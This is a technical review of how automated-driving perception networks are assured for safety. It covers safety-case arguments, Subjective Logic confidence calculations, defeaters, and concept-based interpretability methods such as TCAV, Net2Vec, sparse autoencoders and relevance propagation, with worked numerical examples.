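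Workers sometimes cover a roadwork sign with a bag when the site is closed, and lorries carry signs to the next site. A requirement to detect roadwork signs does not specify what the car should do in either case. Writing the requirement in terms of concepts, such as "uncovered" and "mounted beside the road", would force engineers to decide. However, a list of concepts is itself a specification, and it can omit whatever the engineers did not think of.

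### From a missed object to a crash

Even when a component is well specified, a good test score can be weak evidence that the car is safe. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, point to an earlier safety case template that includes a limit of 89 crashes per million miles for the vehicle and a claim that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images. The template does not show how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

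The researchers, from the University of Waterloo and the supplier Denso, propose an argument to fill this gap. It begins with driving scenarios in which a particular wrong action by the car would lead to a crash, such as waiting to turn left while another car approaches. For each scenario, engineers work out which sequences of perception errors would cause that action. Missing the oncoming car in one image is probably harmless, whereas missing it in many successive images might start the turn. Salay and colleagues call the combination of a scenario and a dangerous sequence of errors a hazardous misperception pattern. In simplified form, the risk is then a sum over such patterns:

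P(crash caused by misperception) ≤ Σ P(scenario) × P(error sequence | scenario) × P(crash | both).

They split the middle factor further by conditions that affect perception but not the car's movement, such as light or fog. Suppose that low sun affects 2% of encounters with roadwork signs, and that the detector misses the sign for too long in 10% of those encounters and in 0.1% of the others. The overall rate of dangerous misses is then 0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.3%, and about two-thirds of those misses happen in low sun. An engineer who did not know that light mattered would see only the overall rate.

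The calculation assumes that all other components work as designed. It also requires a guarantee that engineers have covered every dangerous sequence of errors in each scenario, which is difficult to establish. Even so, it defines how evidence about a component fits into the safety argument for the whole car. Concept evidence could help identify the conditions, but it does not give the probability of meeting the scenario or of crashing in it.

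### Who decides what counts

The automotive standards do not accept or exclude any type of evidence in advance. ISO/PAS 8800 lists categories of evidence, but the manufacturer has to justify what it puts in them. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem et al., 2025) describes UL 4600 as setting criteria for assessing a safety case but no process or requirements for constructing the argument. Burton and Herd found no industry consensus on which methods are sufficient to evaluate a learned function.

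An assessor therefore judges whether each piece of evidence is relevant to its claim and whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, stress that assessors review the developers' case rather than rebuild it, although they may commission independent analyses. Loba and colleagues, whose team includes engineers from the truck maker MAN and the testing company TÜV SÜD, warn that developers often rely on knowledge they have never written down. An outside assessor may not know what a concept activation vector is or when one is misleading.

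Loba and colleagues recommend separating the risk argument, which covers how the design and its tests reduce a hazard, from the confidence argument, which gives an assessor reasons to believe the parts of the risk argument. *Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024) similarly separates primary from secondary evidence. Primary evidence is the test result itself, such as a recall figure. Secondary evidence bears on whether to trust that result, such as how accurate the labels are or how much of the ODD the test set covers.

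Civil aviation shows how much secondary evidence can matter. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a system tested for n hours without failure has only about a 50% chance of surviving another n hours, if nothing else is known about it. Supporting a limit of one critical failure in a billion hours by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. If the developers can justify 95% confidence that the software has no critical faults, n hours without failure make another 10 × n failure-free hours likely. This reasoning suits conventional software better than a perception network, because conventional software may well have no critical faults, while the network will certainly make some errors. Bloomfield and Rushby also expect developers to understand almost completely how the system works, which nobody does for a large network.

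### How much a recall of 99.5% is worth

Herd and Burton calculate the effect of secondary evidence using Subjective Logic, a form of probability theory that keeps track of missing knowledge. It divides an opinion about a claim into belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. For r successes and s failures,

b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

More tests reduce the uncertainty u. When nothing favours either outcome, half of u counts towards success, so the expected value is b + u/2.

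To include secondary evidence, Herd and Burton "discount" the opinion. If t is the belief that the primary evidence is trustworthy, then

b′ = t × b, d′ = t × d, u′ = 1 − b′ − d′.

Doubt about a test makes both its successes and its failures less certain as evidence, because a wrong label may hide a miss or make a correct result look like one. *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (Burton, Herd and Zacchi, 2024) uses opinions that include this uncertainty to assess whether a learned function meets a numerical safety requirement.

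For example, a component with a target recall of 98% passes 39,800 of 40,000 tests, a recall of 99.5%. A check of 1,000 labels finds 3 wrong, so t is 997/1,002, or about 0.995. The supplier of the test equipment also rates it as 99.5% reliable, which enters the calculation as a belief of 0.99 and an uncertainty of 0.01. The adjusted recall is then 98.76%. The last column below gives the lower end of the 95% interval for each opinion.

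| Evidence included | Belief | Uncertainty | Expected recall | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.9950 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | about 99.4% |
| Tests and label check | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 99.25% | about 98.2% |
| Tests, label check and supplier's figure | 0.9801 | 0.0150 | 98.76% | about 96.3% |

The adjusted recall is still above the target, but the lower bound is below it, so the maker cannot claim with 95% confidence that the component reaches 98%. About 131 fully trusted tests would give the same uncertainty of 0.015. More tests would hardly reduce this uncertainty, because it comes almost entirely from the labels and the supplier. The number of label errors is also large compared with the 200 recorded misses, since an error rate of 3 in 1,000 would make about 120 of the 40,000 labels wrong.

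Herd and Burton trained a roadwork detector on German signs. It found 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%. Accounting for the small sample alone gives a lower bound of 95.6%. Adding a measure of calibration, or how well the network's stated confidence matches how often it is right, lowers the bound to 94%. Herd and Burton then varied the share of conditions in the operational design domain (ODD) that the test set covers, and at 90% coverage the lower bound fell to about 70%.

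These figures depend on modelling choices. Herd and Burton acknowledge that further studies must show how well the intervals capture the real statistical uncertainty. Some inputs are also judgements. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) starts from a traffic-cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106, then adds uncertainty by hand because the dataset's quality is not known well enough.

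A more serious limitation for evidence about concepts is that discounting can only add doubt. A maker would usually cite concept attribution to strengthen a test result, for example to argue that a detector that responds to the sign itself will also work on new roads. Herd and Burton mention operators that could reduce uncertainty but leave them to future work. They also note that evidence from explainability methods is often purely qualitative and that more study is needed on how to include it.

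### Defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of a safety case, and there are three common kinds. Suppose a maker claims that its detector does not rely on traffic cones to recognise a roadwork sign, and supports this with a concept attribution close to zero for "cone". A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a test drive on which the detector reported a sign where there were only cones. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, for example that the photographs used to define "cone" may have shown mostly barriers. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is sound. For example, the network might represent cones in several directions of its activation space, while the attribution measured only one.

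A safety case should state such objections because the people who write and review it want the system to be approved or are at least used to seeing approvals. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) warn in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* that human judgement is fallible and prone to confirmation bias. In response, Bloomfield and Rushby say that developers should consider and counter every credible doubt until they are confident that none remains that could change the decision. Some doubts may stay open if the developers identify them and explain why they would not change the decision. Stating a defeater also helps engineers decide what to do next. In the example, they could collect better photographs of cones or test the detector on cones without a sign.

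Researchers disagree about how to quantify the effect of defeaters. One method that Herd and Burton describe counts how many of the known defeaters the developers have eliminated. If they have eliminated three out of five, the confidence is 3/5. This is not a 60% probability that the claim is true, and the developers cannot combine it with a measured recall. Herd, Kelly and colleagues instead propagate belief, disbelief and uncertainty through an argument that contains defeaters. Neither method can account for defeaters that nobody has identified.

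### Six questions for concept evidence

None of these authors offers a checklist for evidence about concepts, but their requirements can be combined into six questions.

1. **Which claim does it support?** Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a claim about "something measured" from one about "something useful", and require an explicit step between them. "Layer 12 contains a direction for red borders" is a measurement. "The detector will miss signs whose border glare has washed out" is useful, because engineers can add it to the list of triggering conditions and test it. Concept evidence that supports none of the goals in the argument has no place in the safety case.

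2. **Does the concept detector measure the named concept?** The concept detector is the simple model that reads "red border" from a network's activations. If most of the example photographs with red borders show daylight scenes, it may have learned to recognise daylight. The maker has to check the labels and test the concept detector on images that separate the two.

3. **Does the output depend on that concept?** Because a network may represent a concept without using it, accurate readings are insufficient for any claim about how the network reaches its output. The maker needs an experiment that changes the concept and records what happens to the output.

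4. **Does the result hold across the ODD?** *CUBICS* (2026) concerns performance estimates for safety-relevant learned components that take the situation into account. Concept evidence needs the same care, because an average over many images can hide differences between situations. A detector might rely on the shape of the sign by day and on the cones at night.

5. **Is its uncertainty quantified?** A concept score needs a sample size and an interval, as a recall does. It also needs a check on whether the score changes when engineers choose different example images or repeat the analysis with a different random start. If a maker has only a qualitative finding, it can still present it, but the assessor then has to judge its weight without a number.

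6. **Does it survive retraining, and is the tool that produced it trustworthy?** Burton and Herd ask makers to show that an update which improves some properties does not unacceptably degrade others. Retraining can also change how a network represents a concept, so the maker has to repeat the analysis on the new version. The same argument calls for confidence in development tools, which should extend to the software that computes concept scores. A programming error there could produce a reassuring result for a network that relies on cones.

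## Finding concepts inside a trained network

Before engineers can check whether a roadwork detector relies on the concept "red border", they have to find where, if anywhere, its activations encode that concept. Researchers call this search concept embedding analysis. Schwalbe describes it as determining whether, how well and in what form a layer contains information about a concept, using a model simple enough that it does not become another black box.

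### Fitting a concept vector

Many perception networks consist largely of convolutional layers. Each of these layers slides small filters over its input and produces one channel per filter. A channel is a coarse grid of numbers, called activations, that covers the whole image, so an activation in the grid's upper left corner describes the upper left of the image. A layer with C channels on an H × W grid has C × H × W activations per image.

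The most common recipe comes from TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), a method that Been Kim and colleagues published in 2018. Engineers run images with and without the concept through the trained network, whose weights stay fixed, and record the activations of one layer. They then fit a linear classifier, which computes a score for each image x:

s(x) = w · a(x) + b.

Here a(x) is the list of activations, w holds one weight for each of them, and b is an offset. The fitting procedure chooses w and b so that s(x) is positive for images with the concept and negative for the others. The concept vector is

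v = w / ‖w‖,

a direction of length one at right angles to the boundary between the two groups. Finally, the engineers test the classifier, often called a probe, on images they held back. The usual score is F1, which combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of real examples found. A small test set says little. If a probe classifies all of 20 held-out images correctly, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence only that its accuracy is above about 86%.

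The result also depends on the images without the concept. If they show only empty roads, the probe may learn "sign" instead of "red border", so those images should include blue signs and red cars.

### From a direction to a location

A TCAV probe gives one score for the whole image and does not locate the concept. Net2Vec, published in the same year by Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi, does. At each grid position p it adds up the channels with fixed weights and marks the position if the sum exceeds a threshold t:

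M(p) = 1 if Σₖ wₖ Aₖ(p) > t, and 0 otherwise,

where Aₖ(p) is the value of channel k at position p. The weights w₁ to w_C form the concept vector. They are the same at every position, so a red border counts wherever it appears in the image. In exchange, Net2Vec needs images in which somebody has outlined the concept. The score compares the mask M with the outline G by intersection over union (IoU):

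IoU = |M ∩ G| / |M ∪ G|.

Suppose a layer has two channels, one with high values on red surfaces and one with high values on glowing surfaces such as brake lights. The fitted weights are 1 and −1, and the threshold is 1. For six grid positions, the mask for "red border" might look like this:

| Position | Red channel | Glow channel | Weighted sum | In the mask? | In the outline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
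| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | no | yes |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | yes | no |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | no | no |

The mask and the outline share positions 1 and 2, and together they cover positions 1 to 4, so the IoU is 2/4 = 0.5. The glow channel keeps the brake light at position 6 out of the mask, but it also removes position 3, where sunlight falls on the border. Researchers usually add up the intersections and the unions across all test images before dividing. If a second image has no red border but the mask wrongly marks two positions in it, that image adds 0 to the intersection and 2 to the union, and the score drops to 2/6, or 0.33.

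### Schwalbe and Schels's proposal for ISO 26262

*Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation* (Schwalbe and Schels, 2020), by two engineers at Continental, proposes using this kind of analysis in safety arguments. Its GSN template includes the goal that the network is unlikely to contain systematic faults. The template supports that goal with tests on representative data, robustness to small changes in the input, and evidence that the network has a sensible internal structure. It divides the claim about internal structure into two goals, that the network uses the essential concepts and that it reasons sensibly with them. A classifier for speed limits, for instance, has to be able to tell digits apart.

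| Proposal | Goal it serves | Tested in 2020? |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the required concepts are present in a layer | The network uses essential concepts | Yes, on a small traffic-sign classifier |
| Enforce missing concepts through further training | The network uses essential concepts | No |
| Split the network at the layer where the concepts appear | Development follows the standard | No |

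To enforce a concept, engineers would add it as an extra output and train the network on both tasks at once. They could also write rules about the concepts, such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian", and retrain the network on counterexamples that a verification program finds.

To split the network, engineers would delete its weakest connections and cut it into two parts, one that turns images into concepts and one that turns concepts into the final output. Schwalbe and Schels expect this to help because the effort of arguing safety grows exponentially with the size of a network. The cut would also restore some of the traceability that ISO 26262 calls for in software, since a requirement about digits would apply to a part that outputs digits. However, the concepts must include all the information the second part needs. If the network also uses the colour of a sign's ring, which nobody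 listed as a concept, the cut either loses that information or passes it on unlabelled. Schwalbe and Schels allow for partial retraining after the split, which would change the network that the engineers had analysed.

Their experiment used a classifier for 15 classes of German traffic signs, with images of 48 × 48 pixels and an accuracy of 98.2%. They probed its third convolutional layer for the digits on speed limit signs. A single grid position covered too little of the image to tell a 3 from a 5, which have the same lower half, so they replaced Net2Vec's single positions with windows of 3 × 4. For the digit 3, the mean IoU ranged from 0.011 to 0.473 depending on how they trained the probe, even though the classifier stayed the same. A low score can therefore come from a badly fitted probe, and a maker has to rule that out before concluding that a concept is missing. A maker who trains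 the probe in a dozen ways and reports the best score may be reporting one that is too high, and needs fresh test images to confirm it.

### What a successful probe shows

In a later overview, *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, Schwalbe (2023) says that any method that produces safety evidence should measure what the claim needs, be known to work, and be applied correctly by engineers. A probe does not meet the first condition for the goal in the 2020 template. That goal is the claim that the network uses essential concepts, while a successful probe shows only that they can be decoded from a layer.

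A probe can accurately detect a concept that has no effect on a network's output. Suppose a network has two activations, where a₁ is 1 when the sign has a red border and a₂ is 1 when it shows a digging figure, and its output is y = a₂. A probe for "red border" that reads a₁ is always right, yet changing a₁ never changes y. More generally, if the output is y = u · a with weights u, adding a concept vector v to the activations changes the output by u · v. This change is zero when u and v are at right angles, even if the probe for v is accurate.

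Researchers have found the same gap in models intended for cars. Vision-language models answer written questions about images, and some developers want to use them for unusual traffic situations. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) studied five such models and a second training variant of one, all with fewer than four billion parameters so that they could run on a vehicle's computer. They used the driving simulator CARLA to generate sets of images that differed in only one concept: whether an object was present, how many there were, where it stood relative to something else, or whether it faced left or right. They then trained linear probes on every layer.

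The probes could detect an object's presence from the middle layers of the image encoder through to the models' last layer. None of the models had a separate direction in activation space for orientation. In some cases a probe read a concept correctly, such as the presence of a pedestrian, but the model still answered the question about it wrongly. The researchers call this a "cognitive failure", and they call it a "perceptual failure" when the probe cannot find the information either.

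Such matched images make it unlikely that the probe has learned something about the background, though a simulator's streets are simpler than real ones. A linear probe can also miss a concept that the network does encode. Theodoridis and colleagues use "not encoded" to mean "not linearly encoded", and they found that the image encoder sometimes preserved orientation implicitly, in the spatial layout of its activations.

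### How stable concept vectors are

Concept labels are expensive. Driving datasets usually mark whole pedestrians, and somebody would have to go back and mark heads and legs. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability*, reduced this work with ICE, an algorithm that finds candidate concepts without labels. It arranges the activations from many images in a matrix A, with one row per grid position and one column per channel, and approximates it by a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

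A ≈ S · V.

Each row of V is a candidate concept vector, a pattern across the channels, and S records how strongly each pattern appears at each position. A person then looks at the image patches where a pattern is strong and names or discards the pattern. From 30 patterns in the object detector YOLOv5, Mikriukov and colleagues kept three, which they named "legs", "head" and "torso".

They pasted the patches onto random noise to make training images for concept vectors, and fitted vectors in ten layers each of YOLOv5 and two other detectors, SSD and Faster R-CNN. All three had learned from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. For each layer the researchers fitted the vector 15 times from different starting conditions, with 80 examples for fitting and 20 for testing, and calculated

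stability = mean F1 × mean cosine similarity between runs.

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The product is high only if the probes separate the concept well and also find nearly the same direction each time. The researchers compared three forms of vector, with one weight per channel, per grid position or per individual activation. These are the best stability values among the ten layers:

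| Detector | One weight per channel | One weight per position | One weight per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.915 | 0.399 | 0.626 |
| SSD | 0.909 | 0.567 | 0.712 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.882 | 0.548 | 0.647 |

The vectors with one weight per activation show why accuracy alone is insufficient. In the seventh layer of YOLOv5, their mean F1 was 0.941, but their mean cosine similarity between runs was only 0.664, which corresponds to an angle of about 48 degrees. The layer has so many activations that very different directions separate 80 examples almost equally well. A claim about how the output changes along the direction for "head" would therefore depend on which run the engineers used. Averaging over the grid, which leaves one weight per channel, largely solves this.

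With one weight per channel, stability in YOLOv5 also rose with depth, from 0.732 in the shallowest of the ten layers to 0.915 in the sixth, as expected for body parts, which are more complex than edges or colours. Mikriukov and colleagues recommend at least 40 to 60 examples per concept and found little gain from using 80. At 60 examples each, a list of 30 concepts would need 1,800 labelled examples, far fewer than the 52,000 images in Hawkins's stop-sign argument. Repeating the analysis separately for day, night, rain and low sun would require four times as many.

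All 15 runs used the same trained detector, so the results do not show whether a concept vector survives retraining. They also show almost nothing about the effect of object size, because the patches came from people who filled at least 20,000 pixels and the researchers varied the scale by no more than 10%. A pedestrian 50 m ahead of a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels is about 70 pixels tall and fills fewer than 2,000 pixels. Theodoridis and colleagues found that probes separated concepts less well as the object moved away, even for a concept as simple as the object's presence. A maker would therefore need separate evidence at the distances where detection matters for braking.

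### Whether different detectors learn the same concepts

A maker that replaces one detector with another would save work if the same concepts appeared in the same places. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) tested this on the same three detectors in *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*. They ran ICE on each detector, turned the patterns it found into masks, and measured how much the masks from different detectors overlapped on 100 test images.

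On portraits of celebrities, each detector yielded five patterns that matched one to one across detectors: hair, upper face, lower face, neck and background. On COCO photographs of people, each detector yielded ten patterns. The researchers could match those for legs, head and background, but some of the others had no meaning a person could name or no counterpart in another detector. They attribute this to the variety of the images and recommend more uniform ones. Street scenes are varied too, so a maker should expect results closer to those on COCO.

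The researchers also fitted vectors for named concepts in many layers, measured how close each of 200 images came to each vector, and correlated these values between layers of different detectors. The correlation depended mainly on relative depth, so a layer halfway through one detector tended to match a layer halfway through another. Faster R-CNN was an exception, with similar information in two regions, one near the beginning and one in the middle. The best of the ten layers for stability also differed, being the sixth in YOLOv5 and SSD but the ninth in Faster R-CNN. Engineers can use relative depth to decide where to look first, but they still need to search each new network. The agreement may also be partly due to the data, since all three detectors learned from the same photographs.

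In *BlueGlass*, a paper from Intel Labs, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) trained probes on two newer detectors, Grounding DINO, which accepts text descriptions of what to look for, and DINO-DETR, which does not. The probes predicted each object's class and position from successive layers of the detectors' final stage. In both detectors, accuracy dropped in the middle layers and then rose to its highest value in the last ones. Information that a probe cannot read in one layer may be readable again two layers later, so a maker who checks only one layer could wrongly report it missing.

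### Sparse autoencoders and concepts nobody listed

A single channel often has high values for several unrelated things, such as red borders and brake lights. Researchers explain this entanglement by supposing that networks represent more features than they have channels. A weighted sum can separate two features, but only if the engineers know about both. Sparse autoencoders try to separate all of them at once, without labels. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

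z = TopK(W_enc · x) and x̂ = W_dec · z,

where z usually has many more entries than x, and TopK sets all but the k largest to zero. Training adjusts the two matrices so that x̂ comes close to x. Because only a few entries, or units, are active at a time, each one tends to specialise, and its column in W_dec acts as a candidate concept vector.

Nandigramwar and colleagues trained such an autoencoder on Grounding DINO and looked at the 64 detected objects that activated each unit most strongly. Some units corresponded to kinds of animals and others to parts of objects, although the detector's training labels did not include parts. One unit, active for hands, often coincided with predictions of a knife or a mobile phone, even in images where the object was missing or hard to make out. A probe would have missed this pattern unless somebody had thought to test for hands. The detector may have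 learned that a hand implies a held object, much as a roadwork detector might learn that cones imply a sign, but the unit and the prediction could also coincide without one influencing the other.

The names people give to units are uncertain too. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that naming a unit after the images that activate it most can fail when the unit does not correspond to one region of the image. Low sun and fog affect the whole image, so units for some of the conditions that matter most for SOTIF could be among the hardest to name this way. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the units as hypotheses to test in controlled experiments.

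Two studies from 2026 apply sparse autoencoders to end-to-end driving networks, which go from camera images to a planned path without a separate perception component. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) inserted autoencoders of different sizes into a driving model called GTRS. When the autoencoder grew from 256 units to 1,024, and the number active at a time from 64 to 128, the model's driving score rose from 0.497 to 0.552. But for the car's speed, acceleration and route command, the average correlation with the best-matching unit fell from 0.85 to 0.76. The larger autoencoder preserved more of the information the model needs to drive but spread single quantities over more units.

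Motzkus and Bernhard also found several units for a car ahead, which differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. Attribution to only one of these units could therefore understate how much the model depends on the car ahead. Some units had no clear meaning, and a strongly active unit did not necessarily support the chosen path. In one scene, a unit for yellow markings at left turns was highly active while the model chose to go straight.

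Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, sorted the units of a planner with a single front camera into four groups by which ones were active together. From the groups alone, they could tell whether the car was to turn left, turn right or go straight in 98.3% of scenes. However, the route command is one of the planner's inputs, so the groups could reflect the command rather than an understanding of the road. When the researchers varied the inputs separately, the image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the units, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining 67% came from the command and the car's recent motion. A group labelled "left turn" may therefore be weak evidence that the planner has seen the junction.

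## Measuring whether the network uses a concept

A probe that finds the concept "traffic cone" inside a roadwork detector does not show whether the detector relies on cones. *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection* (2024) reports that standard performance metrics do not reveal when a detector associates a class with its surroundings, so test scores may not show this reliance either. Concept attribution tries to measure it directly, either by calculating how sensitive the output is to a concept or by changing the concept and recording how the output changes.

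### The TCAV score

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, cut the network at one layer. The part below the cut turns an image x into activations a, and the part above turns those activations into a score h for one class, such as "roadwork sign". The concept vector v comes from a probe and has length one. If the activations move a tiny distance ε along v, the score is almost linear:

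h(a + εv) ≈ h(a) + ε · (∇h(a) · v).

Subtracting h(a), dividing by ε and letting ε shrink to zero leaves the directional derivative, which Kim and colleagues call the conceptual sensitivity:

S(x) = ∇h(a) · v.

The gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the score rises as each activation grows. Suppose a layer has two activations, the gradient is (0.4, −0.2), and the concept vector is (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08. The result is positive, so a small step towards the concept raises the score.

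The gradient usually differs from image to image. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive:

| Image of a roadwork sign | Gradient | S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.08 |
| 2 | (0.3, −0.1) | 0.10 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0) | 0.12 |
| 4 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.00 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the score is 0.75, even though the concept lowers the output on average. The score misses this because it depends only on the signs of the values, not their sizes. An engineer should look at image 4 before reporting the 0.75.

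Random photographs also yield a concept vector and a score. If the network is linear above the layer where the vector is computed, the gradient is the same for every image, so a single random vector scores exactly 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the concept vector many times, typically 500, using a new batch of random images for each refit. They keep the concept only if a t-test shows that the mean score differs from 0.5. This test removed "dotted", which had received a high score for zebras in one layer of an image classifier. With 500 refits, even a mean score of 0.52 may pass, so a manufacturer should report the size of the score as well as its significance.

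The method needs few examples. With 30 pictures per concept, Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried, presumably because training photographs often show somebody lifting a dumbbell.

### Removing the concept

TCAV calculates what a tiny change would do. Engineers can also make a large change, for instance by removing the concept's direction from the activations:

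a′ = a − (a · v) v.

With a = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the product a · v is 2, and removing the concept gives a′ = a − 2v = (0.8, −0.6). In a linear network with the gradient (0.4, −0.2), whose product with v is 0.08, this lowers the output by 2 × 0.08 = 0.16. In a real network the drop may be larger or smaller, and the difference from 0.16 shows how far the local derivative can be trusted. The method assumes that v captures the whole concept and nothing else, and that the upper layers still give meaningful outputs for the altered activations. Many layers replace negative values with zero and so never produce −0.6, which means the output may drop only because the altered activations are unlike those the upper layers normally receive.

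Editing the image requires neither a concept vector nor a choice of layer. Engineers paint out the cones, run the detector again and check whether it still finds the sign. The edit must change only the cones, but painting leaves smudges. For a fair test, engineers also paint out an equally large patch of verge as a control. Low sun is harder to edit away because it affects the whole image, although a simulator can render the same scene with and without it.

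A third approach divides the output among the concepts that produced it. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it backwards, and each unit j distributes its relevance among its inputs i in proportion to their contributions z:

R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) · Rⱼ.

If a channel for the digging figure contributes 3 to a score of 4 and a channel for cones contributes 1, those channels receive relevance 3 and 1. Concept relevance propagation then passes only the cone channel's relevance back to the pixels, which gives a heat map for cones alone. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) applies this to detectors and to networks that label every pixel. The paper treats each channel as one concept, which is doubtful when a channel responds to both red borders and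 brake lights. The propagation rule also has several versions, which give different results.

### What changes for an object detector

A classifier has one score per class, so it is clear which output to explain. A detector with N candidate boxes and c classes produces N × (c + 4) numbers, including four per box for its position. Dreyer and colleagues start from the class score of one chosen box and set all other outputs to zero, which gives a separate explanation for each detected object. Engineers can calculate a TCAV score in the same way, counting boxes instead of images.

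This choice leaves gaps that matter for safety. An explanation of the class score does not cover the box's position, although a requirement may limit the position error. The box may move after an edit, so engineers need a rule for deciding whether it is still the same detection. Removing "leg" from the whole activation grid removes it from every pedestrian in the picture, so the removal has to stay within one box. A missed sign has no reported box, so to explain the miss, engineers have to pick the discarded candidate box closest to the sign's true position.

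### Reliance on surroundings

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), classifiers trained only on the backgrounds of photographs named the right class 40–50% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes a network that learned its own concepts from dash-camera images. Background features dominated those concepts, and the network missed red lights.

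Dreyer and colleagues traced such a dependence in the detector YOLOv6. Relevance propagation showed that channels for dogs contributed to detections of frisbees. When the researchers painted the dog out of one image, the detector missed the frisbee. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee score by about 6% in images with a dog and had no significant effect in images without one. They found a similar pattern with surfboards. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appeared with a person, but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard. Switching off the person channels hurt surfboard detection more than switching off the surfboard channels hurt person detection. A maker can count which objects appear together in its own data to decide which concepts to test. For example, if nearly every roadwork sign in the training images has cones beside it, cones would be among the first concepts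 to test.

In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) controlled the correlation between traffic sign class and background by rendering six datasets of 82 German sign classes, each with 41,000 training and 49,200 test images. Three datasets placed signs where traffic rules make them likely, such as wildlife warnings in the countryside, and the other three used random surroundings. They then measured the share of positive attribution that fell on the sign itself.

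| ConvNeXt-Small, frontal view | Trained with likely surroundings | Trained with random surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Share on the sign, Kernel SHAP | 0.633 | 0.659 |
| Share on the sign, GradCAM | 0.587 | 0.547 |
| Accuracy, likely surroundings | 99.88% | 99.87% |
| Accuracy, random surroundings | 99.80% | 99.83% |

Kernel SHAP, which estimates the effect of blanking out blocks of the image, shows the expected dependence on the background. GradCAM, which weights a layer's channels by their gradients, ranks the two networks in the opposite order. The dependence also has little effect on accuracy here, since moving the first network from likely to random surroundings adds about 40 errors in 49,200 images. Other attention to the background had a harmless explanation. When Sielemann and colleagues trained a network on triangular signs only, the share of attention on the sign rose from 0.58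 to 0.66, presumably because the network no longer needed the sign's edge to tell triangles from circles. They conclude that attention to the background is not in itself a defect. A maker therefore has to specify which kinds of reliance would be wrong before measuring them.

When a maker tests in simulation, a network may rely on the surroundings differently than it does on real images. Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *C-DFF*, compared 2,126 real street images with rendered copies of the same scenes, using a steering network and the two parts of a network that mark the drivable area and the lane lines. For each image, they searched for a small, smooth change to the pixels that would push the output to a target value. They treated the pixels that changed most as decisive and averaged the results for each of 19 classes of scene content, such as road, wall and sky. For the steering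 network, terrain, walls and sky were more decisive in the rendered images, while traffic signs and trucks were less so. Walls and sky were also more decisive for lane lines in the rendered images.

A network can give similar outputs on real and rendered images for different reasons, which weakens any claim that simulated kilometres can substitute for real ones. The steering figures are the least reliable. In a check of 50 searches per network, the median steering search ended 0.40 from its target, five times the researchers' limit of 0.08, while the other two outputs were well within it. Safaei and colleagues note that the maps also vary with settings and random seed, and that passing the study's thresholds does not guarantee safety.

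### Attacks seen through concepts

An adversarial attack changes an image, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a network give a wrong answer. In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024) produced 42,000 attacked images for five classifiers from photographs of eight classes, including taxis, fire trucks and pickup trucks. The attacks changed which concepts the researchers could find in the deep layers and how much weight each one had. When an attack made a network classify a fire truck as a taxi, the weight of the concept the researchers interpreted as the bottom of the cabin went from −7.6 to −25.0, and a new concept appeared that they could not interpret.

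Mikriukov and colleagues then broke the changes that the attacks caused in the activations into a few directions. Moving along one or two of them was usually enough to produce the wrong class. Attacks aimed at the same class had similar directions, whatever class they started from. These networks classify everyday photographs and are not driving detectors, but the result matters for any list of concepts because an unnamed direction can determine the output, and good scores for "cone", "verge" and "sky" do not rule this out.

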